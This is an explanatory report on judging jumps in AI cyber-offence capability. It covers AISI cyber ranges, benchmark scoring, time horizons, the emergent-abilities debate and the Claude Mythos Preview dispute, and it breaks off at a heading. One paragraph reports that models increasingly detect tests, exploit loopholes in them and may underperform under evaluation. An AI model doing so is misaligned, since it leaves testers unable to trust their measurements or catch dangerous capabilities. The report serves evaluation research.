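# Jumps in AI capability, and judging a new system's danger from its early demonstrations

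## AI models, their releases and tests of dangerous abilities

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) release new models several times a year, and testers inside and outside those companies check them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the first of a new generation of models, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both solved the hardest hacking test the institute had ever built. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said of the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). People disagree about what the result shows.

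Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one, namely whether a result was surprising and whether the model is dangerous. A result's surprise depends on how it compares with what people forecast, or could have forecast, beforehand, while judging danger means comparing the model's ability with what someone would need to do serious harm. A result can therefore be surprising, dangerous, both or neither. A dangerous ability stays dangerous even if everyone expected it, and the strength of the world's computer defences has no bearing on whether a result was surprising.

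| | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | Two OpenAI models solve a hacking test that its builders expected to last much longer | An invented case: a model becomes far better at composing crosswords than the trend predicted |
| **Not surprising** | Attackers in autumn 2026 use AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply | GPT-6 Astra scores 52 per cent on a set of evasion tasks, against 51 per cent for an earlier model |

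The AI-enabled cyberattacks of autumn 2026 show that an expected development can still do harm. In September, Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, warned that such attacks would probably grow. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. Two months later, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September. It added that none of the weaknesses was new and that the attackers' tools gave them no new capability. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks had changed, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents.

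One real result comes close to the crossword cell, assuming few people expected it. In the week of the AISI announcement, Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also reported that models from Anthropic had found a new way to attack mathematical problems that secure encryption relies on. Anthropic saw no immediate threat from the method.

The AISI result is more clearly surprising than dangerous. NCSC states its view in the title of *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The private testing firm Irregular, whose own tests of GPT-6 Astra produced the evasion scores in the table, was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets (systems with thoroughly strengthened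 defences). On this evidence, the danger to ordinary networks is better established than the danger to the best-protected ones.

### Models, checkpoints and releases

Each AI model discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. Training adjusts the weights, first on a huge body of text and then towards narrower goals, such as following instructions or writing working programs. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Two checkpoints with the same model name can differ a good deal in ability.

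Some outside tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, used an early checkpoint, while others used a later and much stronger one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces part of the public dispute over the model to that difference. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes more broadly from the same two checkpoints that notable jumps "do not always require new model releases". Dating progress by launch announcements will therefore get some of the dates wrong.

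A developer releases a checkpoint by letting outsiders use it, and the amount of access varies. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Any customer can use most well-known models through a website or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the weights. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run these "open-weight" models.

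Developers usually release models with safeguards, such as training to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring and customer identity checks. In November AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to Constantin. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. Testing without safeguards is the relevant way to judge whether a dangerous capability exists, because it measures what the model can do. It overstates what an ordinary user of the public product could achieve, so measuring what customers can get from the model takes a test with safeguards on.

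### Benchmarks, agentic tasks and token budgets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Most of the cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI collected report the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, called pass@1. OpenAI reports pass@12 for one set of security puzzles, crediting the model if any of twelve attempts succeeds. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.2 for every task, the same model would score 20 per cent under pass@1 and about 93 per cent under pass@12.

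The right scoring rule depends on the purpose. An attacker who can keep trying unnoticed has roughly the pass@12 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts works. If the first failure would raise the alarm, the attacker has only the pass@1 chance, that of a single attempt working.

Benchmarks also contain faulty tasks. CyberGym is a collection of 1,507 past software weaknesses. Epoch AI judged about 5 per cent of the descriptions too vague to show which weakness the model should target, so it treated 95 per cent as the top score. Epoch AI thought even that correction was probably too small. When the best models all score close to the real maximum, a benchmark is saturated and its scores no longer separate them.

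Many newer tests consist of agentic tasks, which a model carries out over many steps, using tools, without a person guiding each step. A program called a scaffold runs each command the model writes and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next command. This continues until the model finishes or runs out of budget.

Testers usually set that budget in tokens, the words or parts of words in which a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of narrow cyber tasks and up to 100 million in its simulated networks. The limit affects results. With 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest narrow tasks on every attempt. When AISI lifted the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

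AISI keeps the cap because, without it, success rates on the narrow tasks are too high for the institute to calculate how long a task the models can handle, and because a constant cap keeps old and new results comparable. However, the capped scores understate what a well-funded user could get. Even at 100 million tokens, AISI judged that more tokens would probably have improved performance, especially for recent models, which gain the most from them. A low cap can therefore hide part of a new model's lead over an old one, and a failure shows only that the model failed with that many tokens.

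### Three kinds of security test

**Capture-the-flag puzzles** come from competitions among security specialists. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and contestants prove success by producing it. Scoring is simple because the flag is either correct or not. AISI sorts its puzzles into four tiers, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and the public benchmark Cybench uses 40 professional-level puzzles from four competitions. Each puzzle tests a few skills on a self-contained target, and the contestant knows that a solution exists. Real attackers can't be sure of that, and they must also connect one success to the next.

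A **cyber range** tests whether a model can link the steps of an attack by having it try to carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network. Experts build AISI's ranges as chains of machines, services and weaknesses, and the model starts with some access to the network. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps.

Testers report both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of attempts it finishes, and these can give different impressions. The US standards agency, NIST, ran the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones" ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens. On average it reached step 17, little more than halfway, but it finished once. For someone worried about attacks, the single success matters more than the average, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work.

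NIST concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The test range "The Last Ones" has no human defenders or defensive software, does not penalise the model for setting off alerts, and includes a route through the network that the designers planted. AISI left out the planted route and added automated defences when it built Zero Energy, the range in the December news, but it also had no human defenders.

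A model's **time horizon** is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, commonly 50 or 80 per cent. Length is measured in the time a human expert would need, which puts many tasks on one scale. To calculate a time horizon, testers first give every task a human time. AISI timed experts on over a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Testers then run the model on all the tasks, work out how its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which it equals the chosen rate.

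AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The institute estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite. The model itself may need more than 16 minutes or much less.

A model's horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. Testers often describe how success falls as tasks get longer with the curve 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the task's length, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success drops. With b equal to 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so the same model could have a horizon of two hours at 50 per cent and thirty minutes at 80 per cent.

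The scale also has few long tasks. AISI's narrow suite has only six that take eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Once a model solves nearly all of them, evaluators can tell that its time horizon is long but can hardly tell how long.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

Cyber tests measure how well a model finds vulnerabilities and how well it builds exploits, two abilities that news reports often merge under "hacking". A vulnerability is a weakness in software, such as a mistake that lets outside data overwrite part of a program's memory. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of that weakness. Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both. A defender who knows of the vulnerability can often repair it without building an exploit, so getting better at finding vulnerabilities can help both sides, while getting better at building exploits is of more direct use to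 attackers.

A working exploit is useful for defense because it proves that a suspected weakness is real, so the software's maintainers don't waste time on false reports.

There is better evidence about models' skill at building exploits than about their skill at discovering vulnerabilities. Benchmarks such as ExploitBench, with 41 vulnerabilities from a web browser component, and ExploitGym, with 898 from several kinds of software, describe a known vulnerability to the model and score what it manages to build. A high score is good evidence that a model can build exploits, but it doesn't show whether the model can find vulnerabilities itself. In June 2026 Epoch AI could find no unsaturated benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities in source code, so it used the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations had recorded over time. That number rises when models improve, but also when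 companies spend more on looking.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models first and have the fullest access to them. They publish the results in system cards, long documents that accompany a release, and several have set thresholds in advance at which they promise stronger precautions. OpenAI calls its highest level "Critical". A model reaches it for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

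- It can find previously unknown weaknesses in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity and without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

Tests on a simulated network can provide evidence on the strategy criterion, but they cannot show that a model would succeed against many real systems. The December result is relevant to that criterion, and AISI said that it supported OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. OpenAI had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

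Outside testing matters because a developer's claims about its own model are open to suspicion. A company has reason to play down a danger that could delay a launch, and critics of Anthropic have accused it of exaggerating how dangerous its model was. AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, often gets models before launch and publishes its findings in blog posts and technical reports. It consults the NCSC on the design of its ranges, and the NCSC writes the advice for businesses.

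METR, a research non-profit, publishes time horizons for software engineering, a broader field than security. AISI used METR's figures to calculate that the 80 per cent time horizon of leading models, excluding Mythos Preview, had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

Epoch AI, a research group, works largely from results that others have published. It combines them into a capabilities index, a single score for a model's ability estimated from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. In 2026 it made a version for cybersecurity from about fifteen benchmarks. Readers of the index don't have to rely on any one test, but it has gaps where others don't publish full results. AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed its second range, "Cooling Tower", but didn't give the average number of steps, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out.

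The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, describes a problem that all of these testers face. It has become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. A model that behaves differently under test may show less than it can do, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A loophole can also make a model look more capable than it is, by letting it score on a task it has not solved. To rule that out, testers have to read through what the model did, step by step, as well as count its successes.

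## What counts as a jump

A jump is a gain from one model to the next that is larger than the earlier trend predicts. Suppose an index of ability has risen by 10 points a year and a developer releases a model every six months. The trend predicts a gain of 5 points per release. If the next model gains 12, it is 7 points above the trend. At 10 points a year, those 7 points would take 0.7 years, so the model is about eight months ahead of trend.

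A jump is a gain larger than the earlier trend predicts, so a large gain may not be one. If scores have been rising by 10 points a year and the developer waits two years to release a model that scores 20 points higher, customers will notice a big difference, but the model is exactly on the trend line. A small gain can be a jump if scores had hardly moved for years.

An acceleration is a lasting increase in the slope of the trend. If the models after the 12-point gain go back to gaining 5 points each, the jump was a one-off, and the new trend line runs parallel to the old one, 7 points higher. If they keep gaining 12 points each, progress has accelerated. The first model looks the same in both cases, so nobody can identify an acceleration from a single release. A one-off jump and an acceleration can also happen together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning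 models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, brought both on three of four measures.

A discontinuity is a jump measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, which is 0.7 years in this example. People usually reserve the word for jumps equal to many years of progress. Measuring in years lets readers compare jumps in very different technologies without a shared unit of performance.

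### The trend line and the set of models

Two people can disagree about whether a new model was a jump because they are comparing it with trends fitted to different sets of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one index. On that index, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 2.09, and GPT-5, released that August, scored 2.65. That is about a year's progress in a little over five months, which looks like a jump.

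But GPT-4.5 was a weak starting point. It was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI's earlier o1 had already scored 2.28. By April 2025 the company had released o3, which scored 2.51. GPT-5 gained 0.14 units over o3 in just under four months, slightly less than the trend predicts.

The rate matters too. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with progress of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. Dividing GPT-5's gain by each yearly rate, and subtracting the time that had passed since the earlier model, gives these results:

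| GPT-5 compared with | At 0.352 units a year | At 0.55 units a year | At 0.689 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 14 months ahead | 7 months ahead | 4 months ahead |
| o3 | 1 month ahead | 1 month behind | 1 month behind |

A difference of one month is well within the uncertainty of such estimates. The two higher rates also come from data that include GPT-5, which pulls the line towards it. A strict test would fit the line only to earlier models.

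Epoch AI tried four ways of choosing the data points: models that set a record on release, the main numbered releases from three large developers, the best score available on each day, and a version of the daily series that filled the gaps between records with straight lines. The straight-line version guards against mistaking frequent releases for faster progress, since developers who release models more often can seem to be progressing faster when they are only reporting progress in smaller steps. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held under all four methods. Checkpoints also complicate the choice, since a chart with one point per model name can show only one checkpoint per model.

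Even when a chart includes many models, an apparent acceleration may not be real. Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and it detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

### The choice of scale

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 per cent time horizon of leading models had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace a one-hour horizon becomes two hours, then four, then eight. Measured in hours, each gain is twice the last, so every new model lies above a straight line through its predecessors and looks like a jump. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same models form a straight line and none is a jump. The choice of success rate affected the trend much less, since METR's 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per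 cent ones but doubled at almost the same pace.

Percentage scores distort progress in another way, because they can't go below zero or above 100. Capability indices deal with this by estimating ability separately from the difficulty of the tasks. The usual formula, which comes from the statistics of exam marking, is

success probability = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply success depends on the gap between the two. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. With a equal to 1, a model whose ability rises from 0 to 2 improves as follows:

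| Task | Difficulty b | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly saturated | −4 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Middling | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Hard | 4 | 2% | 12% |

In all three cases, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose by the same factor, about 7.4. The improvement would look dramatic to someone who saw only the middling task and almost nonexistent to someone who saw only the nearly saturated one. But on that nearly saturated task, failures fell from about 18 in a thousand to between two and three, which would matter to anyone who runs it thousands of times a day.

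A high discrimination, a, can also produce sudden rises. If a were 2, the middling task would go from 50 to 98 per cent. Ho and colleagues apply the formula to whole benchmarks, where a depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. When the tasks are of very similar difficulty, a is high, and scores rise from near zero to near the maximum over a narrow range of ability. When a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, scores rise gradually over the same range.

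The units of θ are arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope a leaves all the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting one benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Saying that a model gained two units therefore means little on its own. Measuring the gain in months ahead of trend avoids this problem, because doubling the units doubles both the gain and the yearly rate. That measure still depends on whether the scale is curved. Ho and colleagues found that equal steps on their index roughly correspond to equal multiples of METR's time horizon, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a time horizon that grows more than sevenfold every year.

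The formula also treats ability as a single number. Several Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than expected from their index scores, and worse on one that uses images. A jump in one skill, such as writing exploits, can therefore barely raise a general index.

### How whole-task scores hide gradual gains

Many agentic tests count a task as a success only if the model finishes all of it. Suppose a task has 32 steps, as AISI's range "The Last Ones" does, and the model succeeds at each step independently with probability p. If any failure ends the attempt, the model must succeed 32 times in a row to finish, which has probability p^32.

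| Reliability per step | Average steps before the first failure | Chance of finishing | Chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% | over 99% |

Raising a model's reliability per step from 90 to 95 per cent makes it almost six times as likely to finish, and raising it to 98 per cent takes the chance past one half. A tester who gives each model ten attempts will probably see the 90 per cent model fail every time and the 95 per cent model finish at least once. This looks like a new ability, but the second model is only somewhat more reliable at steps the first could usually do already.

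*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reverses the calculation to find how long a task a model can finish. Under the same assumptions, a model that completes each step with reliability p can finish tasks of H = ln(s) / ln(p) steps with success rate s. At a 50 per cent success rate, that gives 34 steps for a reliability of 98 per cent and 69 steps for 99 per cent. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so ever smaller gains in reliability per step can support exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish.

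AISI's results show why partial scores are worth recording. AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its 32-step range. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. The best single run at any token budget completed 22 steps. Because no run completed all 32, counting only finished attempts would have shown no progress.

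Real tasks don't satisfy these assumptions, starting with the one that any error is fatal. If a model notices and repairs half its mistakes, a step reliability of 90 per cent becomes an effective 95 per cent, and the chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 3 to 19 per cent, even though the model makes mistakes just as often. METR compared failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from late 2023 with those of a newer model and found that the newer one was markedly better at adapting to mistakes. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows as a weakness of leading systems. In a cyber range, a failed command often uses up tokens without ending the attempt, which helps explain why AISI saw gains of up to 59 per cent when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

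A model's earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total, and supplied the full plan so that only execution could go wrong. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted false answers in the record of earlier turns, and the more errors a model saw in its own history, the more new ones it made. This happened with larger models too, but mostly not with models that reasoned before answering. The move to reasoning models may therefore have increased the length of task that models can complete by more than their accuracy on short tasks would suggest.

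The steps of a real task also differ in difficulty. If a model can do 31 of the 32 steps almost perfectly but nearly always fails the other, its chance of finishing the task is about equal to its chance of passing that one step. A sudden rise in finished attempts would then come from a sudden improvement in one skill, not from many small gains. Distinguishing the two cases requires a record of where attempts fail.

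Researchers have not settled how the risk of failure changes within a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that it stays constant for each minute of work the task would take a human. If so, the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, but METR measured between a quarter and a sixth. After others fitted more flexible curves, Ord withdrew the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk falls as the task proceeds.

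Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that such curves can't establish a falling risk either. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a falling risk. The differences between tasks appear to be large. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, 83 per cent of the sets of runs on the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if runs were independent. Extra attempts therefore help less than a formula based on a single average success rate suggests. In Zhao's four experiments with two open-weight models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions shared, so reliability measured on short tasks may be too high an estimate for long ones.

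These complications make the figures in the table unreliable as predictions for any actual model. Despite most of them, modest gains per step still produce a steep rise in completions when a task requires success at many steps, unless one hard step causes most of the failures.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier argument about language models involved the same arithmetic. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and held that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their examples was three-digit addition and subtraction. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then did far better at 13 billion parameters (weights). Google's LaMDA models made a similar leap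 at 68 billion.

Another example is a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's much larger PaLM later beat chance without any major change of design, so the earlier failure was not a fixed limit.

Wei and colleagues recognized that the scoring might be partly responsible for the sudden rises. An exact-match score gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, so it can make many small improvements look like one sudden one. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because some sudden rises occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer.

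*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent jumps come mainly from how answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability of about p^L, the formula used for the 32-step table. A smooth rise in p then looks like a jump on long answers. The paper acknowledges that tokens are not really independent, but the approximation matched the published curves well.

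They tested the idea in three ways:

- **GPT-3 arithmetic.** When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden rise became a smooth one. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the small models turned out to do better than chance.
- **Published claims.** In a collection of over 200 tasks called BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.
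- **Image models.** By choosing a suitably harsh metric, they made sudden "abilities" appear in models that nobody had thought of as showing any.

This is good evidence that scoring produced many of the reported leaps. It doesn't show that scoring produced all of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in their paper that language models might still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

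Critics accepted much of the arithmetic but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist, objected that the paper gave no way to predict which metrics would show a leap or when, so the abilities remained unpredictable in practice. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps persisted with continuous metrics and single-step tasks. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gave the example of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where even a smooth measure of the model's error had a large kink.

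Later experiments partly support both sides. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, instead of by size. On eight of twelve test sets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold on the exam questions remained when the researchers scored the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so strict scoring had not caused it. Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the slope of the trend changed from zero to positive without a jump. Still, anyone who extended the flat part of the line would have failed to predict the improvement.

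In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance can also cause sudden rises. They trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers than they had seen in training and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but any single series of increasingly large models could jump from the failing group to the successful one. The two groups remained distinct under a continuous metric. The same pattern appeared when the researchers reset the final layers of a small language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture that included exam questions.

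Developers cannot afford to train a leading model hundreds of times, so nobody knows how far this applies to such models. If it does, one release may outperform another partly by chance, and a jump between them would be weak evidence about the next release. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) finds the evidence for emergence incomplete, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly.

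### Whether a jump made by the metric is real

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it leaps on a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly on a finer one. The answer depends on what the metric is for. A researcher studying how models learn has reason to prefer the finer metric, because the leap may not reflect a sudden change inside the model. But people who need the task done may care only about the pass-or-fail result. In Wei's example, a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for 37.

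The same applies to an attacker who must complete every step of a break-in to gain anything. A model whose chance of finishing rises from 3 per cent to 52 per cent has changed from a tool that nearly always fails into one that works about half the time. The smooth rise in the reliability of each step explains this jump, but the jump is still real because its consequences are just as large.

Pass-or-fail scoring is not always the right measure of harm, though. An attacker who gets through 20 of 32 steps may already have stolen passwords worth selling, and a skilled person can take over where the model gets stuck. In those cases, the average number of steps completed is a better measure than the number of finished attempts, and the threat grows more smoothly than the completion rate does.

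Finer metrics are most useful for forecasting. Wei says they must predict the result people care about, and he had seen no substantial evidence in the emergent-abilities debate that any did. Step counts in a cyber range are more promising, because a model finishes the range by completing the steps. Counting steps also lets testers learn from fewer attempts. If a model's true completion rate is 3 per cent, a tester would need about 99 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success, while every failed attempt shows how far the model got.

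## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. Over the next two months, several analysts measured how far ahead of the earlier trend the model was. On cyber tests alone, their estimates ranged from about three weeks to seven months. Most of the difference comes from a few choices about which tests to use and which models to compare, and later results showed that some of those choices had misled people.

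### What Anthropic claimed and why it restricted the model

Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers with little human guidance. Zero-day vulnerabilities are weaknesses that a program's makers don't yet know about.

The card's most informative comparison with older models uses the browser Firefox. Anthropic removed some of the browser's defences and asked several models to turn crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in one version into exploits that could run an attacker's code. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview was far more reliable. Almost all its successes used the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them, and Mythos Preview still beat the older models.

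Anthropic restricted the model because the skills that help defenders repair software would also help attackers break into it. Partners in its Project Glasswing programme could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction, and the company still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. Whether the restriction was justified is a separate question from how much more capable the model was than earlier ones.

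Anthropic also claimed that its models' general ability had been improving at a rate that "bent upward" in the period before Mythos Preview. Nine days after the announcement, it released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company's own chart showed Opus 4.7 behind the restricted Mythos Preview.

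### The rival measurements

Anthropic measured general ability with its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. In May the newsletter Point Estimate published *How good is Mythos?*, which analyzed only public, quantitative results. AISI estimated time horizons on its own suite of narrow cyber tasks, and in June Epoch AI placed the model on its new cybersecurity index.

| Measurement | Data | Method | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
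|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general ability | Hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal | Distance above a line through earlier Claude models | About 5 months ahead | Not compared |
| *How good is Mythos?*, general ability | Public benchmark scores | Estimated position on Epoch AI's general index | About 1 month ahead (range −1 to 3.7) | Not estimated |
| *How good is Mythos?*, cyber | Public results from AISI, Microsoft and CyberGym | A separate trend for each test, then pooled | 0.75 months ahead | 1.36 months ahead |
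| Epoch AI, cyber | About fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit-building | One combined index with one trend line | 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) | About 3 months ahead (1 to 5) |
| AISI, cyber | Its own narrow tasks, with 2.5 million tokens each | Growth of the 80 per cent time horizon | Well above trend, no figure in months | Well above trend, no figure in months |

### Two ways to read Anthropic's index

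Anthropic built its index with the method of Ho and colleagues, using about 300 models. Outsiders can't reproduce the scores because most of the benchmarks are internal. The company fits its trend lines only to Claude models that set a company record.

When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview stood about 5.8 points above it, and Opus 4.7 stood about 1 point above it. In time, those distances are:

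- Mythos Preview: 5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months ahead of trend.
- Opus 4.7: 1.0 / 13.6 = 0.07 years, or just under one month ahead.

The five-month figure is rough. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, gave the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview 158.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 156.2 to 162.8. An error of that size would put the lead between about three and nine months, even if the trend line were exact. The interval is wide because few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to test the model properly. Anthropic worried most about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

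The April card compares slopes instead of distances. Anthropic picked an earlier model as the point where the trend bends, fitted one line before it and another after it, and divided the second slope by the first. With the bend at Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after releasing Opus 4.6, so on this reading it made as much progress in those two months as it would have made in 8.6 months at the old pace.

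Part of the gap between 8.6 months and five months comes from a difference in counting. Two of the 8.6 months would have been expected under the old trend anyway, so subtracting them would put the model about six and a half months ahead. The rest of the gap comes from differences between the two fits.

The slope ratio is also less stable, because the second line covers only two months and one new model. If Anthropic had announced the same model four months after Opus 4.6 instead of two, the ratio would have halved to about 2.1, while the lead would have shrunk by only two months. Moving the bend back one model, to Opus 4.5, cuts the ratio to 1.86. Months ahead of trend is therefore a better summary of a single release. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd read Anthropic's later chart as showing about six months of progress in two, or a lead of about four months.

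### AISI's changing trend

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the first rate the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second about 5.9-fold. AISI made this revision before it tested Mythos Preview, so cyber progress already looked faster by then.

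Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI could not say precisely by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

Uncertainty about a model's horizon can change the estimate of how far ahead of the trend it is by several months. On an exponential trend, a model whose horizon is k times the predicted length is ahead by log₂ k doubling times. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a model is 4.7 months ahead if its horizon is twice the predicted length and 9.4 months ahead if it is four times. These two cases are hard to tell apart using tasks no longer than 12 hours.

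The February trend looks fairly robust. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. On METR's software tasks, AISI calculated that adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time slightly, from 4.2 months to 4. AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

### Three weeks or seven months on cyber tests

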